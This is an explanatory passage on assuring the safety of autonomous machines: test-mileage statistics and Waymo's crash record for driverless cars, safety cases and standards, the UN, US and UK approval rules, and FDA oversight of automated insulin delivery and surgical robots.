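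Counting less serious events also reduces the miles of testing needed. In an email to fellow safety engineers titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes rather than deaths, since driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep most crashes from killing anyone. He estimated that this would take about a million miles. Thomas (2016) replied that the driverless cars must face the same conditions as the human drivers they are compared with, and equally often.

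Even then, the argument holds only if deaths fall in proportion to crashes. If a driverless car crashed half as often as a human driver but each crash was three times as likely to kill, deaths would rise by half. This could happen if the car made different mistakes from a human driver, such as driving on with someone trapped underneath.

### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three doesn't use anything engineers knew about the car before the test. Conservative Bayesian inference uses this knowledge without requiring an assessor to state detailed beliefs she can't justify. Suppose she has studied the design and its safety monitors, and is 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. She has no firm view about the other 10%. The method uses the set of detailed beliefs that gives the least favourable answer while still fitting these statements.

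If nobody has died, the least favourable belief is that the car is either exactly 100 times safer than a human driver or very slightly worse than one. (A much worse car would probably have killed someone already.) Each mile without a death then shifts the odds towards the safer car:

odds after n miles = odds before × e^((p − ε)n)

Here p is the human death rate per mile and ε is one hundredth of it. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 (90% confidence) and needs 19 to 1 (95%). The odds have to grow by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. If she had started with 10% confidence, the odds would have to grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. The rule of three's 275 million lies between the two, so it can be too strict or too lenient, depending on the assessor's initial confidence.

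If one person dies during testing, the formula of Zhao and colleagues requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. The least favourable belief is then that a good car would be almost perfect, so a single death is strong evidence that this car is not a good one.

The result also depends on the initial 90% confidence, and Littlewood and Strigini's question about where such confidence comes from still applies. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that decides when to intervene. They found that if its log counts errors without separating needless interventions from missed dangers, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when she tries to use the log cautiously.

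### Waymo's record

The largest set of real-world data comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same parts of Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
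| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault. The first row works out at about three crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

The human figures are open to dispute because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. The comparison leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven little, and doesn't adjust for the time of day. It also leaves out crashes that a Waymo car may have helped to cause without touching anyone, because police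 data don't count such vehicles either.

The average human driver is arguably too easy a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers. But if such drivers had serious crashes at half the average rate, Waymo's rate would still be about 90% lower than theirs.

Waymo chose the method and did the analysis, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, made its own comparison and judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated cars were serious enough that police would probably have recorded them. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles was 68% below the human rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. This gap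 is smaller than the one Waymo found, but it covers minor crashes as well as those that hurt people.

The data say less about deaths. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles that seemed impractical in 2016, but that figure applies only if nobody dies. The company does not report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Even if none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the rule of three would allow a rate of up to 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human 1.09. If all three were fatal, the limit would be about 2.9 fatal crashes. (The human figure is a national average for all roads, so it is only a rough yardstick for city streets.)

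The indirect evidence is better. It would be surprising if crashes that seriously injure or kill people had become 95% rarer without any fall in deaths. Waymo has also replayed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software avoids many fatal human mistakes, but replaying human crashes can't reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

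A direct answer may be only a few years away. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gave the total at the end of March as more than 220 million miles, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the next three months. If Waymo's cars kill half as many people per mile as human drivers do, showing it would take roughly 1.1 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula. At the current pace, the fleet would reach that total in a little over four more years. But Waymo could collect these miles only by putting the cars into service, so the results couldn't have helped anyone decide whether to allow that.

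### What a software update does to old evidence

These calculations assume that the car stays the same. Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware releases, because splitting them up would leave too few for firm conclusions about each one. The combined record is a reasonable measure of what the service has done so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next release. An update can remove ten small faults and add one that kills people. Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that only a long run without failures seems able to rule out such a fix.

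Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the evidence from an old version still counts for a new one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to satisfy the assessor who started with 90% confidence. How many miles the new version must drive depends on how sure she is that it is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
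|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt that the new version is at least as safe as the old one adds many test miles, because the least favourable belief is that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is bad. The old version's clean record is no evidence against this. If the assessor is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs more miles than the old one did. She had studied the old design and was 90% confident that it was 100 times safer than a human driver, whereas she believes only that the new one is probably no worse than the old.

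The same problem arises when a machine's surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in winter and will now drive in summer. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. They keep the software fixed and leave updates for later work.

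An argument that the two versions are similar can therefore save a lot of test driving, but only if it justifies near certainty. Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. Learned components make similarity even harder to measure, because retraining a network can change most of its weights, and comparing the weights doesn't show how differently the car will drive.

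A more promising approach is to keep part of the car unchanged. If a simple, separate safety monitor prevents most crashes and stays the same from one release to the next, Zhao and colleagues think it may be reasonable to treat the crash rate as constant. They call this only a first approximation, because new driving software may create kinds of danger the monitor has never handled.

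## What is a safety case, and how is it used to approve driverless vehicles?

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of claims, such as "the shuttle stops for pedestrians", evidence, such as a test report, and reasons why the evidence supports the claims. Before a driverless vehicle carries its first passenger, its developers may have track tests, simulations, a hazard analysis and some supervised driving. None of these is enough on its own to show that the vehicle is safe enough, so the developers have to explain in the safety case how the combined evidence shows it. Britain made oil companies write safety cases for their offshore platforms after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

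### A safety case for a shuttle

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle along two kilometres of road between a railway station and a hospital. It starts from one broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones for each hazard it has found, such as hitting a pedestrian or braking so hard that a standing passenger falls. One branch of the case might look like this:

1. Top claim: the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers on this route at up to 20 km/h, in daylight, without snow or ice.
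2. Claim about one hazard: the shuttle will hit someone who steps out seven metres or more ahead of it at most once in 100 years.
3. Argument: people step out like this about ten times a year, so the shuttle may fail to stop for at most one in 1,000 of them.
4. Evidence: in 3,000 staged crossings on a test track, the shuttle stopped short of the dummy every time.

By the rule of three, this is just enough evidence to support the argument with 95% confidence. The seven-metre figure depends on the brakes. At 20 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the shuttle needs about 6.1 metres to stop. The safety case needs a separate claim for people who step out closer than that, perhaps that the shuttle slows down beside parked cars.

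Now a reviewer points out that every dummy was a standing adult. The shuttle serves a hospital, so some of the people crossing will be in wheelchairs, and the tests don't show that its sensors detect them. Engineers call an objection like this a defeater. It removes the support for the claim about pedestrians, which the top claim depends on, though it doesn't prove that the shuttle would hit a wheelchair user. The company could repeat the tests with wheelchairs, walking frames and children, or add a laser scanner that stops the shuttle for any object in its path. It couldn't solve the problem by excluding wheelchair users from the claim, because they would still be crossing the road.

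### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is a US standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, first published in 2020. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise collision came up earlier. It lists topics for a safety case to cover, many of which a design team might forget, such as dirty sensors, skipped maintenance and passengers who misbehave. Developers must always address some of these topics, but may leave out others if they justify the omission. An independent assessor must also evaluate the safety case. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and doesn't require any particular sensor or test.

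The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the vehicle is in service. For the shuttle, one indicator would be how often pedestrians step out in front of it. If this happens 50 times a year instead of ten, the claim about pedestrians is no longer supported, even if the shuttle hasn't hit anyone.

Good indicators give warning before anyone gets hurt. The European Commission tested some candidates on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study of ordinary drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But these were human drivers, and a driverless car may crash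 for reasons unrelated to following too closely.

UL 4600 leaves the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable and to argue for its choice. A company could therefore carefully cover every topic in the standard and still aim for a level of safety that the public would reject.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the loss for the British government, reported in 2009 that escaping fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct. The hazard had existed for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, and Haddon-Cave thought that work had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

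He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence.

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, argued in 2011 that safety cases themselves encourage this failure, because engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would have them look for ways the system could cause harm, early enough to change the design. She also found little evidence that safety cases make systems safer than other kinds of regulation do.

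Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He and Leveson disagree about whether the Nimrod's safety case was a bad example of a useful method or a typical result of a flawed one. A single accident can't settle this, and nobody seems to have run a good comparison.

### Can a better process prevent this?

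Critics of Leveson's view often propose independent assessors, but these help only if they have the time, expertise and access to find problems, and can refuse to sign. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which according to Haddon-Cave approved BAE's work without reading BAE's reports.

Another reply is to make the search for counter-evidence part of the method. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, want developers to record possible defeaters next to each claim, along with how they resolved them. In the shuttle's case, the objection "the dummies don't represent the people on this route" would stay in the document with its answer. This addresses Leveson's complaint fairly directly. But somebody still has to think of the objection, and a team that has already made up its mind could list only defeaters it knows how to answer.

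Developers can also state how confident they are in each claim, which makes it harder to hide a weak one. Suppose the top claim depends on ten smaller claims, and the developer is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, its confidence that all ten are true is about 60%. In the worst case, where no two claims would be false together, it falls to 50%. To be 95% confident in all ten, the developer would need 99.5% confidence in each. Most of these figures would be judgements, though, and could give false precision to a guess, as AECL's figure of 10⁻¹¹ did for the Therac-25.

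All three measures seem worth having, mainly because they give an outsider something specific to attack. The evidence that they work is thin.

### Where the vehicle may drive, and who is responsible for driving

The limits on route, speed, light and weather in the shuttle's top claim make up its operational design domain (ODD). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's guide to the draft UN rules, lists what a manufacturer must describe: geographic limits, road type and speed limits, weather, light and other road users.

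A narrow ODD makes the safety case easier, because the company has fewer situations to test. But the shuttle then has to notice when it is leaving the ODD. If it starts to snow halfway to the hospital, the shuttle needs to recognise the snow and reach a mitigated risk condition. The safety case therefore needs a claim for each limit in the ODD that the shuttle will respect it.

SAE International's full scale of driving automation has six levels.

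| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in when necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its ODD | Takes over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its ODD and brings itself to a stop if necessary | Nothing |
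| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could | Nothing |

People often read the levels as a ranking of quality, but they measure neither safety nor skill. The shuttle is at Level 4 although it can drive on only two kilometres of road. A Level 2 car may steer itself across a continent, but its driver has to catch its mistakes. A company can't make a prototype safer by calling it Level 4. (SAE may have just revised the levels, since the agenda for a UN meeting on 7 December 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs lists it, includes a discussion of "SAE J3016-2026".)

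### Three standards for three kinds of failure

The shuttle could fail to stop for a wheelchair user because a camera cable breaks, because low sun dazzles a working camera, or because the neural network was trained on too few examples of wheelchairs. The car industry has a different standard for each of these causes.

ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as the broken cable. It grades each hazard by severity (1 to 3), by how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous (1 to 4), and by how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (1 to 3). The standard gives the grades in a table, which is equivalent to adding the three scores. A total of 10 gives the strictest grade, D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Hazards with lower totals need only ordinary quality control.

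Removing the driver can tighten the requirements for parts that haven't changed. Brake failure in a car with a driver could be fatal (3) and the brakes are in constant use (4), but most drivers might manage to stop some other way (2), so the total is 9. In the shuttle nobody can do that, so that score rises to 3, the total becomes 10, and the brakes need grade D.

ISO 21448 applies to the low sun, since no component is broken. Engineers sort situations by whether they already know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. They then try to fix the known dangers and search for unknown ones until they can argue that few enough remain. This standard fits the Tempe crash best, since Uber's software had no way to classify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

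ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for learned components, including how to specify the training data, evaluate the trained model and monitor it in use. It overlaps with ISO 21448, which covers working systems that have limitations, such as a network that misses wheelchairs. Once engineers know about such a limitation, ISO/PAS 8800 is meant to help them decide which photographs to collect.

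None of these standards covers the whole safety case for releasing a vehicle. A broader document, BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*, gives guidance on design, testing and monitoring for Level 3 and 4 systems. It exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published, presumably including most robotaxis now on the road.

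### Two UN rules with different legal force

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving at Level 3 and above. It adopted the same requirements in two votes, under two treaties whose members partly overlap.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Parties include | EU, Japan, South Korea | US, China, Canada |
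| Legal effect | Binding on the countries that apply it | None until a country writes its own rule |
| Approval | An authority approves each type of vehicle | Each country decides |
| Do other parties accept the approval? | Yes | No |

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said in June that the rules should enter into force in about a month, but that was too early for Regulation No. 185. In a treaty notification dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them do. CTV News puts the number of parties at 62, so 13 objections would block it. That is unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. If the regulation isn't rejected, it will become binding around the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or say they won't apply it yet.

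The global technical regulation needs no such period, but it requires much less of countries. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency, explains that each party is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text. If a country decides it can't, it notifies the UN and gives its reasons.

### What manufacturers have to show

Both texts rely less on pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's processes and its argument that the vehicle is safe, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said when he presented them (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

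The manufacturer must run an externally audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from the first design until the last vehicle leaves the road. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers in the US, objects that good procedures don't guarantee any particular level of safety. That is true, and the FAA has made a similar complaint about the planned standard for neural networks in aircraft. The UN rules partly address this problem by also requiring a safety case for the vehicle.

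The safety case must contain claims, arguments and evidence, and an authority or designated assessor reviews it. The January 2026 draft also called for an independent review, but according to the Alliance it didn't specify the reviewer's qualifications or whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The Alliance wants companies to be able to use their own staff from a separate department. Insiders understand the system better than outsiders, but they also have more to lose by delaying a launch. An outside firm approved the Nimrod's safety case, so the lack of qualification requirements seems at least as serious a gap.

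Manufacturers have to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that their simulations are credible. The Alliance calls the draft's rules on this "extremely prescriptive", because they extend to the qualifications of the people who build the simulation. MEMA (2026), which represents parts suppliers, says the draft has no clear criteria for when an authority should accept a simulation's results. These complaints are compatible, because a manufacturer could document its simulation in great detail and still not know whether an authority would accept the results.

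Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report safety-relevant events. The Alliance thinks the draft's injury threshold was too low, because "medical attention" could include getting a bandage from a pharmacy. Too many trivial reports could make the important ones harder to notice, but minor events also reveal a problem sooner than deaths do.

Some of the draft's rules directly govern how the vehicle behaves. After a collision, it must stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs it to move. Cruise's robotaxi would have broken this rule in San Francisco. The Alliance points out that help may take a long time to arrive in some places, so the car could block the road for much longer than the brief wait Koopman recommends.

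Newer end-to-end systems fit badly into this framework because a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing how to drive. The shuttle's safety case could make separate claims about detecting people and about braking, but an end-to-end system offers fewer places to divide the argument. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the drafting group consider specific requirements for such systems, citing concerns that it is hard to see why they made a decision, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident.

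### The competent and careful driver

The vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is stricter and harder to measure than the comparison with average drivers in Waymo's published crash statistics. The Alliance quotes NHTSA's admission that the data and methods for such performance standards "do not yet exist".

The draft UNECE guidance names two families of methods, one based on a reference driver and one based on behaviour, and does not recommend one over the other. The manufacturer chooses the method and has to explain how it defined the driver and applied that definition.

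A reference driver can be a simple model. Suppose it takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h it stops in about 30 metres. If a child runs out 35 metres ahead, the model stops in time, so the automated car has to as well. If she runs out 20 metres ahead, the model hits her, so an automated car that also hit her would still pass. But a car that reacted in 0.2 seconds, with the same braking, could have stopped in under 17 metres. Used on its own, the human benchmark would allow some collisions that a good automated car could avoid.

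As well as relying on the safety case, the rules require that the vehicle's driving not cause a collision. The Alliance considers this unachievable because sensors get blocked and other people act unpredictably. It would prefer to require only "the absence of unreasonable risk", which the rules use as a general principle and which is easier to comply with but no easier to measure.

The UN forum could adopt the guidance explaining Regulation No. 185 in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The regulation could become binding about two months earlier, so the first applicants and authorities may have to work from a draft.

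### Self-certification in the United States

US carmakers certify their own vehicles. They declare that a car meets the federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes and airbags, and can then sell it without prior approval. NHTSA investigates afterwards and can order a recall. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that there is no federal standard for automated driving, so the declaration doesn't cover how well the software drives. States can also require their own permits, as California does.

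The UN approach doesn't fit easily into this system. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, and "competent and careful" is not an objective standard. The Alliance adds that NHTSA has no legal power to review safety cases before release, and that no country has the technical capacity to review them as deeply as the UN text expects. The Alliance's members would benefit from avoiding such a review, but its point about capacity is serious. The FAA's failure to understand MCAS shows what can happen when an authority doesn't understand what it is approving. A lack of capacity, though, is as much a reason to hire engineers as to drop the review.

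The Alliance suggests a compromise: NHTSA would require and audit safety cases without making companies wait for approval. For now, the agency is working on voluntary guidance. A July 2026 notice proposed chapters on topics including safety cases and safety management, and comments are open until July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules. Sidley thinks the US almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its own law, though companies that want to sell abroad may follow it anyway.

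### Authorisation in the United Kingdom

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle legally counts as self-driving only once the government has authorised it. The vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the government must write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must answer for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a vehicle that doesn't need anyone in charge on board must have a licensed operator. A person in the driving seat is generally not liable for how the car drives itself.

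The Act makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The reviewer of a safety case depends on its author to disclose evidence against its claims. A criminal penalty can deter someone from hiding a failed test, but it does little when people sincerely believe that an unsafe aircraft is safe, as they did with the Nimrod.

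The technical requirements will probably draw heavily on the UN rules (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). In July 2026 the British government still had to write much of the detail on approval, licensing and monitoring, so nobody can yet compare the results of the British and American systems.

### The Waymo school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped bus. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

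On 10 December 2025, Waymo filed a formal recall for a defect that could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive past it. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. Waymo said it had updated the software on all affected cars by 17 November.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) stresses that opening an inquiry is not a finding against Waymo.

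The video and the schools' records revealed this problem. Waymo's crash statistics could not have, because they don't include cars that illegally pass a bus without hitting anyone. This is a good reason to monitor traffic violations as well as crashes, and to collect reports from people outside the company. If a car's software wrongly treats passing a bus as legal, the car might not log it as a mistake.

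It also shows why "we have fixed it" should be a separate claim with its own evidence. Unlike deaths, encounters with school buses are common enough to measure. If 3,000 cars each met one stopped bus a week, the fleet would have as many encounters in a week as the shuttle had in all its track tests. By checking these encounters, Waymo or NHTSA could have found out within weeks whether the update had worked.

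Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires a recorded violation, and most schools were closed for part of that time.

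## How are medical machines that treat patients on their own approved?

A driverless car that can't handle a situation can usually pull over and wait. Medical machines often have no safe way to stop, because stopping a treatment can also hurt the patient. Stopping the Therac-25 was less risky, since a patient can usually wait a day for radiotherapy. Stopping insulin is more dangerous for people with type 1 diabetes, who make little or none of it themselves. The body needs this hormone to use glucose, and without it they can become dangerously ill within hours and die within days. Too much insulin can lower their blood glucose so far that they lose consciousness and die.

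Automated insulin delivery systems adjust the dose every few minutes, even while the user sleeps. Their designers have had to decide what counts as a safe state, because both too much and too little insulin can kill.

### How the machine chooses a dose

A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes. Software called the controller uses the readings to choose an insulin dose, and a pump delivers it under the skin. The dose changes the person's glucose, which the sensor then measures, so engineers call this a closed loop. Users still have to tell most systems when they eat, because a meal raises glucose faster than the insulin can lower it.

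That delay is the main difficulty. Insulin from a pump takes about an hour to reach its strongest effect and keeps working for several hours, and the controller can't take it back. The controller therefore has to keep track of how much insulin is still active in the body. A simple version of the calculation is

dose = (G − T)/S − A

Here G is the current glucose, T is the target, S is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose, and A is the active insulin. Suppose a woman's glucose is 210 mg/dL, her target is 110, and one unit lowers her glucose by 50. She needs 2 units, but if 1.5 units from an earlier dose are still active, the controller should give her only 0.5. A controller that left out A would order 2 units now and about 2 more at each reading until her glucose began to fall. In 20 minutes it would order 8 units, enough to lower her glucose by 400 mg/dL.

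Designers can also limit the dose directly, so that a wrong reading does less harm. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) suggests limits on the amount delivered, how fast that amount changes, and the total over time, including any dose the body hasn't yet responded to.

Because insulin acts slowly, the controller also has to respond to where glucose is heading. Control-IQ, a controller from the US company Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. In its normal mode it responds as follows:

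| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stops background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces background insulin |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps to the preset rate |
| 160 to 180 | Increases background insulin |
| Above 180 | May also give an extra dose, at most once an hour |

If the woman's glucose is 100 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a straight-line prediction puts it at 40 in 30 minutes. The pump should stop delivering insulin now, even though 100 is a healthy value, just as a car has to brake while an obstacle is still some distance away.

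### Which state is safe?

Neither stopping insulin nor continuing it is safe indefinitely. Low glucose can make someone pass out suddenly, while the harm from missing insulin builds up over several hours. Pausing the pump is therefore a good response to low glucose for an hour but a bad one for a whole night.

When the controller stops receiving sensor data, it can't determine which danger is closer. Designers generally have the pump return to a background rate that the user or a doctor set in advance. The Omnipod 5, another automated system, does this after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to a clearance summary published by Innolitics. The pump then delivers no more than that rate until it receives a valid reading.

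When the sensor is off, the pump falls back to a preset rate. Ordinary insulin pumps deliver insulin this way all day, so doctors know the risks fairly well. The preset rate can still be wrong, for example after hard exercise, when the body may need much less insulin and the rate could push glucose too low. The pump is fail-operational rather than fail-safe in the way a robot arm is, and its fallback gives the user time to notice the alarm and replace the sensor.

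### What the FDA requires

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes, and a new type of device starts in class III, the strictest. In December 2019 the agency put Control-IQ in class II instead, subject to conditions called special controls. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) wrote these conditions into federal regulations. Other companies can now use a less demanding route called a 510(k), in which they show that their controller is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and meets the special controls. The FDA cleared Medtronic's software for preventing low glucose this way in February 2026 (*510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026).

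The special controls respond to specific risks, including these:

| Risk | What the maker must provide |
|---|---|
| The controller orders a wrong dose | Clinical data from the people who will use it, in realistic situations |
| It works less well in children | Data from children, or a warning against using it for them |
| The sensor or pump isn't good enough | Performance specifications, and normally only sensors and pumps of FDA-cleared types |
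| The connection drops | Tests showing that treatment stays safe during and after the gap |
| Nobody can work out what went wrong | A log of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections |
| Nobody reports a malfunction | A plan that divides complaints and investigations among the makers |

The last requirement matters because different companies may make the sensor, the controller and the pump, and each could blame the others.

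The regulation repeatedly requires evidence that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", which lets the agency expect more as the technology improves. But the regulation sets no maximum rate of dangerous lows and no safety integrity level, so an outsider can't learn from it how safe a controller has to be.

IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for controllers that respond to measurements of a patient's body, also focuses on how developers work. It applies to both conventional controllers and neural networks. Its introduction warns that classical software validation may not be enough to show acceptable risk under all conditions (IEC, 2020). Developers must specify how the patient's body should respond, such as how quickly glucose should settle and how far it may overshoot. They must also analyse disturbances such as meals, define a fallback mode, and verify and validate the controller.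 The FDA's 2023 guidance recommends following the standard but doesn't require it.

The guidance also describes how a controller that works well can hide a patient's decline. For example, if a ventilator gives a patient more and more oxygen as his lungs fail, his blood oxygen stays normal and no alarm sounds, so the nurses may not notice he is getting worse until the ventilator reaches its limit. The FDA therefore recommends that such machines show how much they are delivering and warn staff when they approach their limits.

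### What the main trial showed

Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues reported the main trial of Control-IQ in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. They randomly assigned 112 people to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without closed-loop control. Over six months, the Control-IQ group spent 71% of the time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, up from 61% before the trial. The other group stayed at 59%. The adjusted difference between the groups was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.

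Nobody in either group had severely low blood sugar. One person in the Control-IQ group developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by lack of insulin, after the part that carries insulin from the pump into the body failed.

This is strong evidence that Control-IQ improves everyday glucose levels, but much weaker evidence about rare emergencies. The 112 users had about 56 years of combined use. By the rule of three, seeing no severe lows in that time is compatible with as many as one per person every 19 years, or more than 5,000 a year among 100,000 users. The special controls allow the FDA to require further data collection after a controller goes on sale. According to MobiHealthNews, the agency warned when it authorised Control-IQ that wrong doses could still occur.

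### A safeguard that stopped the insulin

In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps, which can run Control-IQ. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), the pumps could falsely detect a blockage and stop delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted them. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths linked to the problem. We can't turn that count into a rate without knowing how many people used these pumps and for how long.

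Stopping the pump makes sense when a blockage is real, because little insulin is getting through anyway, and if the pump kept pushing, the backed-up insulin could arrive all at once when the blockage cleared. But stopping after a false alarm deprives the user of insulin. False alarms are hard to avoid in a device that checks itself often. A pump that checked for blockages every five minutes and was wrong once in 10,000 checks would stop the insulin needlessly about every five weeks.

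The safeguards had a gap because they relied on a person to restart the pump. When the sensor fails, the pump keeps delivering insulin at the preset rate, but when the pump detects a possible blockage, the user has to respond and may be asleep. In its 2023 guidance, the FDA had told makers to consider how long people take to respond to this kind of fallback.

Other self-checks have caused similar trouble. The Mobi vibrates during alarms, and according to an FDA notice, its software could wrongly detect that the vibration motor had failed. The error could stop insulin delivery, and Tandem had reported four serious injuries from it, according to MedTech Dive. It is hard to see why a broken vibration motor should stop insulin delivery while the pump can still sound alarms, although the user would be more likely to miss one.

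### Keeping a surgical tool out of a forbidden region

Surgical robots have an advantage over insulin pumps because a surgeon is there throughout and can take over. Software limits called virtual fixtures can also restrict where the tool goes, even while the surgeon is guiding it.

Before a knee replacement, for example, the surgeon marks on a scan which bone to remove. A tracking system lines up the scan with the patient's leg, so the robot can calculate the distance d from the cutter to the edge of the permitted region. It can then limit the cutter's speed towards the edge:

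v ≤ kd

If k is 2 per second, the cutter may approach the edge at up to 20 mm/s from 10 mm away and up to 2 mm/s from 1 mm away. Once it reaches the edge, it may move along it or back from it, but no further forward. The safety filter that slows a car as it nears an obstacle works the same way.

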